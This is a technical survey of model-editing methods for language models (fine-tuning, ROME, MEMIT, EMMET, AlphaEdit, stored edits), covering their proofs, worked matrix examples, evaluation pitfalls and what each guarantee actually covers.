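# Changing facts in language models: what is proved about fine-tuning, closed-form edits and meta-learned editors

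## Language model facts, ways to change them, and kinds of guarantee

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing what a trained language model outputs about one fact without changing the rest of its behaviour. Some of the facts a model learns during training are wrong from the start, and others go out of date, such as when a president leaves office. Training a new model to fix them is far too expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have developed cheaper ways to change single facts, or thousands of them. Some of these methods come with theorems, but what the theorems guarantee varies a great deal, and most cover something narrower than the text a user reads.

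### How a transformer completes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, two components add something to each vector: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should get the highest probability here. The model then chooses a token, appends it to the prompt and runs again to get the next one.

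A feed-forward network has two weight matrices, U and W, with a nonlinear function σ between them. It turns an incoming vector x into k = σ(Ux), then multiplies k by W to get the output Wk, which the layer adds to the token's vector. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a kind of lookup table, in which k is the query and Wk is the stored information.

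Experiments led them to look there. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored internal vectors to their original values, one at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring one vector in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention contributions only 1.6.

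The field takes its terms from this result. For the prompt about France, the key k is the vector that enters W at the token "France", the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the vector Wk that W returns. To make the model answer "London" instead, W would have to return some other vector v. The residual r = v − Wk is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. An edit adds a matrix Δ to W, and it writes the new fact exactly if Δk = r.

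The same matrix also handles every other subject, so editors collect a sample of preserved keys, K₀ = [k₁, …, kₙ], whose values V₀ = WK₀ should not change. Meng and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia text. An edit leaves all these values unchanged if ΔK₀ = 0. But if k is a weighted sum of preserved keys, then ΔK₀ = 0 forces Δk = 0, so no change to W can both edit the fact and keep the preserved values.

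### Four ways to change a fact

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new statement. It computes the gradient (the direction to move the weights to make the new answer more likely) and takes some steps in that direction. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) repeats the common criticism that plain fine-tuning damages unrelated knowledge, while *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes that reputation to the way earlier work applied the method.

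Closed-form edits, often called locate-then-edit in papers, solve a linear equation for Δ instead of training, given the key, the residual and the preserved keys. ROME, by Meng and colleagues, edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT edits thousands at once, and AlphaEdit confines Δ to the null space, the directions orthogonal to all preserved keys.

A meta-learned editor is a second network, called a hypernetwork, trained on many example edits to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a better weight change. The best-known one is MEND. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) needed more than seven hours to train MEND, which then made ten edits in about half a second.

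Stored edits leave the original weights unchanged and keep the correction elsewhere, with a trigger that controls when it is applied. In SERAC, a classifier checks whether a new prompt falls within the scope of a stored correction and, if so, passes the prompt to a separate small model. GRACE keeps a table of internal vectors and swaps in a replacement when the current vector is close to an entry. Other systems retrieve the correction as text and put it in the prompt. In the tests reported in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), this approach beat every weight-editing method.

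### Four measures and two datasets

Suppose an edit moves the capital of France from Paris to London, a false fact that Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use as an example. Researchers usually ask four things about the result:

- Efficacy (many papers call it reliability): "The capital of France is" now yields "London".
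- Generalization: so does a paraphrase, such as "Which city is France's capital?"
- Locality, or specificity: "The capital of Germany is" still yields "Berlin".
- Portability: "Which river runs through the capital of France?" now yields "the Thames".

Each score is the share of test prompts that get the right output. For locality, the right output is usually the original model's output, even when that output was wrong.

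Single edits look weakest on portability. Yao and colleagues changed the university that the computer scientist Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, then asked which city he lived in as a student. The answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME reached 99% efficacy, but the edited model answered only 51% of such one-step questions correctly. With MEND, the figures were 98% and 11%.

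Two datasets supply most of the test prompts. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering set with rewordings of each question. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, contains 21,919 false statements, chosen because the unedited model assigns them low probability. Each comes with paraphrases and with prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the old answer. For example, an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome should not change where the model places other Paris landmarks.

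The choice of dataset matters most for locality, because zsRE draws its unrelated prompts from a huge range of facts, and an edit rarely affects facts so distant from its subject. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, specificity on zsRE fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but the same kind of fine-tuning cut specificity on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects from 78.1% to 40.4%. A good locality score on zsRE is therefore weak evidence that an edit left other facts intact.

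CounterFact's original scoring is also lenient, because an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. An edit from "Paris" to "London" would pass even if the model gave "London" 3%, "Paris" 2% and an irrelevant word 60%. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) required an exact match instead. It also tested edits on queries with the opposite meaning, where a real change of knowledge should score very low, and concluded that most of the apparent gains came from shortcuts.

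### Scores that supply part of the answer

A larger distortion comes from teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, the tester appends the full correct answer to the question, runs the model once and reads its prediction at each position. For example, the correct answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola". A model that would have started with the wrong first name is still given "Horacio" before it predicts the surname, so it can score half the marks for an answer it would never have generated. In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so one wrong token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

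In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the field's usual tests of model editing with realistic ones. They took 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited the correct answers into models that had got them wrong. The average success rate was about 96% under the usual tests, but six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat under the realistic ones.

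The realistic test changed four things at once, so that gap does not isolate the effect of teacher forcing, although people often quote it as if it did. The test added task instructions to the prompt, let the model generate freely, let it stop by itself instead of cutting its answer to the length of the correct one, and had another language model judge the result rather than counting matching tokens. Yang and colleagues also varied these settings separately on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions. The table gives success rates in percent for prompts without task instructions.

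| Method | Family | Teacher forcing, token match | Free generation cut to length, token match | Free generation cut to length, model as judge | Free generation with natural stop, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | fine-tuning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| ROME | closed-form | 98.5 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 47.8 |
| MEMIT | closed-form | 96.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| GRACE | stored | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 30.1 |
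| WISE | stored | 90.8 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 4.6 |

Teacher forcing alone accounts for a few points here, or fourteen for WISE. It accounts for more when the prompt includes task instructions, with fine-tuning dropping from 93.7% to 80.0% and GRACE from 41.2% to 3.6%. But the scores collapse in the last column, where the answers are not cut off. The edited models tended to start with the correct answer and then keep generating text. Some repeated the name they had just given, and one answered "April 1st" but added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". Both kinds of failure give the user a bad answer, but repeating a correct name is different from contradicting it, so how far to count this against the edit is debatable.

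Most researchers have since accepted the criticism. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure. Ren and colleagues also tested free generation, with a model judging the meaning of each answer, and again found that every weight-editing method fell well short of the near-perfect figures in earlier papers. On a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, single edits succeeded 36% of the time with ROME and 43% with AlphaEdit.

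### What a theorem could promise

Tests like these sample a model's behaviour. A theorem can cover cases that nobody tried, but which cases depends on what it is a theorem about. At least five promises are possible:

- The edit prompt gets the new answer. ROME's equation comes with the condition (W + Δ)k = v, so the edited matrix returns exactly the wanted value for the edit key.
- Listed inputs keep their outputs. A null-space edit satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, which protects the preserved keys and nothing else.
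- Unlisted inputs are rarely affected, with a stated probability. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, store a correction behind a detector that responds only near one internal vector. They bound the chance that another prompt sets it off, using a measure of how many dimensions the model's internal vectors effectively occupy. The more dimensions, the smaller the chance.
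- The weights stay bounded over many edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, prove such a limit for one way of applying closed-form edits in sequence. It rules out runaway growth of the weights, but no particular answer follows from it.
- Every input in a defined region obeys a constraint. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, in which every input between 0.5 and 1.5 must produce an output between −0.8 and −0.4. There are infinitely many such inputs, yet for networks made of linear pieces it is enough to check finitely many corner points.

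These guarantees can also be layer-level, meaning proved about the output of one weight matrix, or model-level, meaning proved about the text the whole model produces. ROME's condition is layer-level, so it does not ensure that the model will produce the word "London". The wanted value v comes from a numerical search for a vector that makes "London" likely, and no theorem ensures that the search succeeds. The vector at "France" changes with the words before it, so Meng and colleagues use its average over about fifty random openings as the key k. In a real prompt the key is k + d for some difference d, and the edited matrix returns v + (W + Δ)d instead of v. That output then passes through the remaining layers, with their attention and nonlinear functions, and ROME's condition does not constrain any of them.

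Model-level guarantees exist, but their coverage is limited. *FORGE* (2026), a method for repairing toxic output, has the repaired model write out its full sentence and accepts the repair only if a toxicity scorer rates that sentence acceptable. This checks the text itself, but the result is only as reliable as the scorer. Because the check runs the model on each prompt, it covers only the samples used in the repair. The same method also gives an exact guarantee for single tokens: the top-ranked token at every protected position stays on top, but only listed positions are protected.

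Yao and colleagues formally define a successful edit as one that changes the output for every input within its scope and for no input outside it. Both sets of inputs are open-ended, so they can't be listed in full. People can ask for the capital of France in any number of ways, and changing one fact can require changes to others. Cohen and colleagues point out that editing a model to place Rome in France instead of Italy would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome. Their benchmark of 5,000 edits includes only consequences within two steps of the edited fact.

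Sometimes nobody can say what follows from an edited fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit stating that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both men could then be American, Canadian or some other nationality, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing. More ordinary edits raise the same difficulty. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the edit doesn't determine the new address. A set of preserved keys or protected prompts therefore cannot be complete even in principle, and a proof about the set doesn't cover any other prompt. The probability bound of Sutton and colleagues does cover unlisted prompts, but it limits only how often an edit interferes with them. None of the five promises covers whether the model draws the right conclusions from its new fact.

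## Closed-form edits to one weight matrix

Of all the changes to a single weight matrix that store a new fact exactly, ROME's provably alters the matrix's outputs for the preserved keys least. MEMIT doesn't require an exact fit and instead minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the new facts and on the preserved keys. The proofs of both results use only basic calculus and matrix algebra, and a matrix with four entries is enough to show every step.

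### A matrix as a memory

The idea of using a matrix as a memory dates to work by Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson in 1972. To store pairs of keys and values, one chooses a matrix W so that Wkᵢ is as close as possible to vᵢ across all pairs, in the least-squares sense. Multiplying W by a key then returns its value or something close to it. If the keys are linearly independent, every pair fits exactly. But the number of independent keys can't exceed the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, and with more keys than that, the returned values are approximate.

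Unlike a database, which returns nothing for an unknown key, a weight matrix W returns an output for every key. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the stored keys span the whole space, a new key is a weighted sum of them, and W returns the same weighted sum of their values.

For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let the preserved keys be (2,0) and (0,1). W returns every key unchanged, so it returns (1,1) for the key (1,1). Suppose an edit should make it return (1,3) instead, so that the residual r is (0,2). The key (1,1) is half the first preserved key plus the second, so its value is always half the first preserved key's value plus the second's. Any edit that adds r to this value must therefore change at least one of the two preserved values.

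### ROME: an exact fit with the least damage

ROME looks for the Δ that minimises ‖ΔK₀‖² subject to Δk = r. The quantity ‖ΔK₀‖² adds up the squared changes in all the preserved values, so it measures the damage. The solution takes four steps:

1. Define C = K₀K₀ᵀ, the sum of the outer products kᵢkᵢᵀ of the preserved keys.
2. Introduce a vector μ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and set the derivative of ½‖ΔK₀‖² − μᵀ(Δk − r) with respect to Δ to zero. This gives ΔC = μkᵀ.
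3. If C is invertible, then Δ = μ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.
4. Put this into Δk = r, which gives μ = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k).

The result is

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

In the example, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25. The rows of Δ are (0,0) and (0.4,1.6). The edit fits exactly, because 0.4 + 1.6 = 2. It changes the value of (2,0) by 0.8 and the value of (0,1) by 1.6, so the total damage is 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2. The formula Δ = rkᵀ/(kᵀk), which ignores the preserved keys, also fits exactly, but its second row is (1,1) and its damage is 5. ROME does less damage because it puts most of the change in the second coordinate, where the preserved keys are smaller.

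Two useful facts follow from the formula. The least possible damage is |r|²/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so an edit costs less when its key is unlike the preserved ones. And for any other key q, the edit adds the residual multiplied by

(qᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

This share is 0.4 for (2,0) and 0.8 for (0,1). Every key the matrix receives has such a share, which should be near 1 for keys from paraphrases and near 0 for keys from unrelated subjects.

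The original proof by Meng and colleagues assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit to some set of stored facts, which nobody can check. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) show in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that this assumption is unnecessary. They measure the damage against what W returns now, as above, and get the same formula for any W. C must still be invertible, which requires as many independent preserved keys as a key has entries. Meng and colleagues sampled 100,000 keys, far more than the 6,400 entries in each key. If the preserved keys had no component in some directions, an edit along those directions would do no damage, and null-space methods try to exploit this.

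### MEMIT: many facts and a softer constraint

For a batch of facts, put their keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and their residuals in a matrix R. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop the exact fit and minimise

λ‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖ΔK₁ − R‖².

The first term is the damage, the second is how far the edits fall short, and the number λ sets the balance between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, and therefore

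Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

In the example with λ = 1, the matrix λC + kkᵀ has rows (5,1) and (1,2), and the second row of Δ is (2/9, 8/9). The edit adds 10/9 where the residual is 2, so it makes only 56% of the wanted change, but the damage falls from 3.2 to about 0.99.

For a single fact, MEMIT's change is ROME's change multiplied by s/(λ + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. As λ approaches zero, MEMIT's change approaches ROME's.

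| Edit | Second row of Δ | Share of the wanted change | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the preserved keys | (1, 1) | 100% | 5 |
| ROME | (0.4, 1.6) | 100% | 3.2 |
| MEMIT, λ = 0.1 | (0.37, 1.48) | 93% | 2.74 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1 | (0.22, 0.89) | 56% | 0.99 |
| MEMIT, λ = 10 | (0.04, 0.18) | 11% | 0.04 |

The mathematics does not determine λ. Editors estimate the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text and multiply it by λ, typically 15,000, which gives the old knowledge the weight of 15,000 average keys. In the MEMIT tests on GPT-J, a higher λ improved specificity but lowered efficacy and generalization, and the combined score peaked near 10,000. The best value differs between models. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, 2024) edited Llama-3-8B in batches of 1,024 facts and found that raising λ from 50,000 to a million lowered efficacy from 97.7% to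 33.2% and raised the score on neighbouring subjects from 73.2% to 87.6%.

MEMIT made mass editing practical. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, it scored 98.9% on efficacy and 88.6% on paraphrases under the dataset's lenient scoring, while the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which helps with large batches. When Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli restricted it to one layer, it still handled up to 4,096 facts at once on GPT-J, but only 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and 256 on Llama-2-7B.

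### EMMET: one objective, two constraints

ROME and MEMIT therefore solve the same problem. Both limit the change to preserved values while writing new ones, but ROME treats the writing as a hard constraint and MEMIT treats it as a penalty. Gupta and colleagues filled in the missing case, a hard constraint on many facts at once, and named it EMMET:

Δ = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹.

With one fact, this is ROME's formula. With several, the matrix K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁ has to be invertible, so the edit keys must be linearly independent. Even when they are, an exact edit can do great damage if the keys are nearly dependent. Suppose the batch in the example also contains the key (1,1.1), whose value should stay as it is. Two almost identical keys now need different changes to their values. The only exact solution has the second row (22, −20) and causes damage of 2,336. MEMIT with λ = 1 instead changes both values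 by about a third of the residual and causes damage of 0.37.

Gupta and colleagues encountered this instability in real batches and fixed it by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁, which makes the fit inexact. Multiplying out the two formulas shows that EMMET with α added to the diagonal is identical to MEMIT with λ = α. Even without this change, an exact fit for 10,000 arbitrary facts is impossible in GPT-2 XL, because at most 6,400 keys can be independent.

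Gupta and colleagues had hoped that a hard constraint would do less harm to the model's other abilities. But EMMET and MEMIT edited almost equally well in batches of up to 10,000, and with batches of 256 they degraded Llama-2-7B similarly on four language tasks. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edit key is only an approximation, so matching its value exactly brings no benefit. That may be true, but the batch results are weak evidence for it because they compare one soft constraint with another.

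Single edits give a cleaner comparison of ROME and MEMIT. With one edited layer, both reached 100% efficacy on GPT-J and scored within 0.2 points of each other on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT scored lower on paraphrases (91.7% against ROME's 96.7%) and higher on neighbouring subjects (82.8% against 80.8%), as expected from its softer constraint. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as edits accumulated, ROME kept 100% efficacy on each new fact until the model broke down, while MEMIT stayed below 100% but forgot about a third as many of the earlier edits.

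### What the theorem covers, and code that computed something else

If C is invertible, ROME's Δ is the unique minimizer of a quadratic problem, so no exact edit to that matrix can do less total damage for the same k, v and preserved keys. MEMIT's Δ is also the unique minimizer of its own weighted sum. Both proofs are complete, but they take the layer, the value, the key and the preserved keys as given. They show only that the total is minimized, so a single preserved value can still change a lot.

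A theorem also gives no protection when the code computes a different formula, as happened with ROME for about two years. Researchers had noticed that certain single edits wrecked a model, leaving it repeating one word. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, searched the mathematics for a reason, found none, and then found one in the released code. The method calls for the key averaged over random openings, but the code used this average, k̄, in some places and the key from the bare prompt, k°, in others:

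Δ = (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk°).

This change still returns exactly v for k°, so an efficacy test does not detect the problem. But it no longer minimises the damage, and the denominator can come close to zero. In the example, if k̄ = (1,1) and k° = (1,−0.24), the denominator is 0.01, the second row of Δ becomes (81, 324), and the damage is about 131,000. With ROME's real formula, which would use k° throughout, the damage would be 34.

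*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured this denominator in real models. On GPT-2 XL, it averaged 9.6 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that broke the model. The worst of these raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 69 to about 26,000. Nearly all the edits that broke the model had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, and its key is very different from the key the same word has later in a text. Newer models such as Llama-3 mostly avoid this problem because they insert a special token before the prompt.

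Using the averaged key everywhere solved the problem. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the corrected code raised the paraphrase score from 96.3% to 99.1% and the score on neighbouring subjects from 75.8% to 80.6%, while efficacy fell from 99.9% to 99.7%.

### Whether the edited layer holds the fact

Meng and colleagues chose the layer that ROME edits by causal tracing, the noise-and-restore experiment that pointed to the middle feed-forward networks. On average, edits generalized best at the layers that tracing picked out. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether this also holds for individual facts.

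Hase et al. (2023) traced where GPT-J stored 652 facts that it completed correctly, then edited each fact at several layers. Many facts traced to layers that ROME and MEMIT don't edit, such as layers 16 to 20. Yet ROME raised the probability of the new answer by 99% of the possible amount at layer 6, and by more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

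The choice of layer matters, but tracing where a fact is stored doesn't help to make it. Yoon and colleagues skipped tracing and tried 1,000 edits at each layer of Llama-3-8B. Layer 1, counting from 0, worked best, and it is much earlier than the middle layers that tracing had suggested for older models.

This evidence is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't require W to contain the old fact. An edit adds a residual that later layers turn into the new answer, and this can work wherever the old answer came from. But the evidence weakens the interpretation that ROME overwrites a stored fact. Yan and colleagues describe an edit as a patch that counters the old knowledge without removing it.

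The choice of token also has exceptions. Meng and colleagues edit at the last token of the subject's name, but their traces show that "Windows" triggers recall of the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", and that "Electric" contributes little to recalling where "Mitsubishi Electric" is based.

### Whether the value is right

To find v, ROME freezes the model, replaces the output of W at the subject's last token with a trial vector, and adjusts that vector by gradient descent for up to 20 steps. The search minimises the sum of two terms. The first is low when the new answer is likely after the prompt, averaged over random openings added before the prompt. The second is low when the model completes "France is a" much as it did before, which should keep the model treating France as a country. The trial vector's effect passes through all the later layers, so the problem is not convex and gradient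 descent may stop at a poor solution.

Efficacy scores near 100% show that the search usually makes the new answer likely. But it does not take into account the text after the answer, which is consistent with the finding that edited models often begin with the right answer and then ramble. The one extra prompt is also the search's only protection for other facts about the subject, and it is a weak one because ROME's key represents the subject alone. The edited matrix therefore outputs the same v whether the prompt is about France's capital, its language or its neighbours. Meng and colleagues call the resulting errors essence drift. After GPT-2 XL was edited to say that Microsoft developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, it described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

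The size of the change in value is also a compromise. Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound for a simplified model in which the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer. The change must be large enough to close the old answer's lead in score over the new one and then give the new answer a lead. Real models have many more layers in between, so the bound is only a guide. MEMIT limits the size of the change. On GPT-J it can be at most three quarters as long as the vector it modifies, and on the larger GPT-NeoX at most three tenths. Both limits are practical settings that no theorem supports.

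### Whether the key stays the same

The formula for shares gives the effect of an edit on a prompt whose key differs from the edit key. If a paraphrase in the 2×2 example has the key (1, 0.5), it receives 60% of the edit. Whether 60% is enough to change the answer depends on the rest of the model.

Averaging the key over random openings helped in Gupta and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, where edits scored 95.8% on paraphrases, against 88.7% with the key from the bare prompt. But an averaged key represents only prompts that resemble the ones used to compute it. Yang and colleagues tested an extreme case, the single-word subjects whose edits used to break GPT-2 XL. When they used the averaged key throughout, the model no longer broke, but only 5% of the edits worked, because the test prompts began with the subject and so had a very different key. When they put a random opening before each test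 prompt, the success rate rose to 100%.

More ordinary changes to the prompt also change the key. Yan and colleagues computed a normalised version of qᵀC⁻¹k, which is 1 for identical keys, for 100 facts on Llama-2. When they reworded the subject, for instance from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", the similarity usually fell below 0.4, and some reworded subjects were no more similar than random keys. Adding unrelated text around the prompt lowered the similarity less, to between 0.2 and 0.9. ROME's success rate was 100% on the original prompt, 90% with long unrelated text and 61% with reworded subjects.

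### Whether the preserved keys stand for what should be kept

The matrix C is supposed to represent everything the layer already does. The Wikipedia sample used to estimate it includes keys from all kinds of tokens, not just those in subjects' names. MEMIT explicitly assumes that the old keys behave like a random sample of inputs.

A random sample gives most weight to common keys. A rare subject adds almost nothing to C, so an edit can greatly change that subject's value while the total damage stays small. Because the sample comes from an encyclopedia, keys from program code or dialogue count only as far as they resemble encyclopedia keys. Even a perfect sample would not separate two subjects with nearly the same key. In the 2×2 example, an unrelated subject with the key (1, 0.9) would receive 92% of the edit.

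Yan and colleagues found many such collisions in about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The closest match for "Michael Jordan" was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", the first name of another basketball star. They conclude that an edit to Jordan would inevitably affect such passages. Their scores show an overlap, but they don't measure how much the model's output for Kobe Bryant would change, because they are raw values of qᵀC⁻¹k and must be divided by kᵀC⁻¹k to give shares of the edit. Tests on related facts suggest that the effect of a single edit is usually small. ROME left 96% of such facts intact in the same study, and in the original experiments on GPT-2 XL the score on neighbouring subjects fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%.

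## Null-space edits and the promise to leave other knowledge unchanged

ROME and MEMIT keep the damage to preserved values small, but neither reduces it to zero. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) aims to eliminate it by allowing only weight changes that have no effect on the preserved keys. Several later editors build on this method. Its theorem is correct and has a two-line proof, but it needs directions in which no preserved key has any component, and real models usually have no such directions. In practice, the method therefore relies on an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

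### From preserved keys to a projector

AlphaEdit takes 100,000 preserved keys from Wikipedia text, much as MEMIT does, and computes an edit in four steps:

1. Decompose C = K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of C. Each has an eigenvalue, which is the sum of the preserved keys' squared components along that direction.
2. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero and put them side by side in a matrix Û.
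3. Form the projector P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps its part along the chosen directions and removes the rest.
4. Consider only weight changes of the form ΔP, and choose the one with the lowest total cost.

The cost is

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + β‖ΔP‖².

The first term is how far the new edits fall short, as in MEMIT. The matrix K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, so the second term protects those. The third is a size penalty, whose weight β Fang and colleagues set to 1. MEMIT's penalty for changing preserved values is missing, because the projector is supposed to make it unnecessary. Setting the derivative to zero gives

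ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + βI)⁻¹.

Decomposing C = K₀K₀ᵀ takes less memory than decomposing K₀, because in GPT-2 XL C has 6,400 columns and K₀ has 100,000. The two matrices have the same left null space. If xᵀC = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx, the squared length of K₀ᵀx, is also zero, so x is orthogonal to every preserved key. P depends only on the preserved keys, so it can be computed once and reused for all later edits.

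The proof of preservation is short:

- Each column of Û is orthogonal to every preserved key, so ÛᵀK₀ = 0 and PK₀ = Û(ÛᵀK₀) = 0.
- Therefore (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀ = V₀.

This holds for any Δ, however large, and after any number of edits. It also holds for every weighted sum of preserved keys. If every token of a text has a key that is such a sum, the edited layer's output for that text doesn't change, so later layers receive the same input as before. If this is true at every edited layer, the model's output for that text doesn't change either. A small but nonzero change doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can amplify it.

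The theorem doesn't ensure that the edit itself works. For one fact and no earlier edits, the formula reduces to

ΔP = r(Pk)ᵀ / (β + |Pk|²),

and the edited matrix makes a share |Pk|²/(β + |Pk|²) of the wanted change. If the edit key k has a large component outside the span of the preserved keys, the share is near 1. If k is a weighted sum of preserved keys, then Pk = 0 and nothing happens.

### When no eigenvalue is zero

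Fang and colleagues note in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so their experiments keep every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a later null-space method, uses a threshold for the same reason. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026), which gives AlphaEdit's cutoff as 0.02, points out that C normally has full rank. Its true null space then contains only the zero vector, so an exact null-space edit cannot change the weights.

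Full rank is expected because the sample has far more keys than a key has entries. A smaller sample would leave a null space. In GPT-2 XL, 1,000 preserved keys would leave at least 5,400 of the 6,400 directions free, but the theorem would then cover only those keys and their weighted sums. Exact protection therefore requires a sample too small to represent what the model knows.

The 2×2 example has the same problem. Its preserved keys are (2,0) and (0,1), so C has eigenvalues 4 and 1. Neither is zero, so no exact null-space edit exists. If an editor sets the cutoff between them, it treats the weaker direction as empty. Then P has 0 and 1 on its diagonal, and the edit for the key (1,1), without a size penalty, has the second row (0,2). This edit doesn't change the value of (2,0), but it changes the value of (0,1) by the whole residual.

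| Edit, each fitting the new fact exactly | Second row | Change to value of (2,0) | Change to value of (0,1) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the preserved keys | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Approximate null space | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ROME | (0.4, 1.6) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

When C is invertible, ROME always does the least total damage in this comparison, because its theorem covers all exact edits, including those through an approximate null space. A size penalty doesn't change the order. If it halves both edits, the damage falls to 1 for projection and 0.8 for ROME. For a single edit to one matrix, projection therefore can't reduce the total damage below ROME's. It can only distribute the damage differently, by sparing the strong directions and putting all the change in the weak ones.

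A weaker guarantee survives the approximation. Let τ be the cutoff. The damage from a change ΔP is a sum over the kept directions, each contributing its eigenvalue times the squared length of the change along it, and every one of these eigenvalues is below τ. Therefore

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ τ‖ΔP‖².

If C is an average over keys instead of a sum, the bound applies to the average squared change. The exact theorem holds for edits of any size, but in this one the bound on the damage grows with the size of the edit. For a sequence of edits, the relevant size is that of the total change in the weights.

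### Leakage and its repair

Liu, Liu and Li measured "knowledge leakage", ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where Δ is the sum of all edits so far. This is the square root of the damage, and it would stay at zero if the null space were exact. Over 2,000 successive CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's, both with and without the term that protects earlier edits.

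BetaEdit restores the penalty that AlphaEdit dropped, λ‖ΔPK₀‖², while keeping the projector. This term would be zero if the null space were exact. BetaEdit also adds the keys of earlier edits to C and recomputes P every 1,000 edits, because AlphaEdit's projector covers only the original preserved keys. EvoEdit addresses the same gap by removing the directions of each new batch from the projector.

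Restoring the penalty brings back the trade-off that AlphaEdit was meant to remove. On Llama-3-8B after 5,000 edits, a λ of 10 or less left both efficacy and specificity near zero, while a λ of 10,000 gave high specificity but made new facts harder to write.

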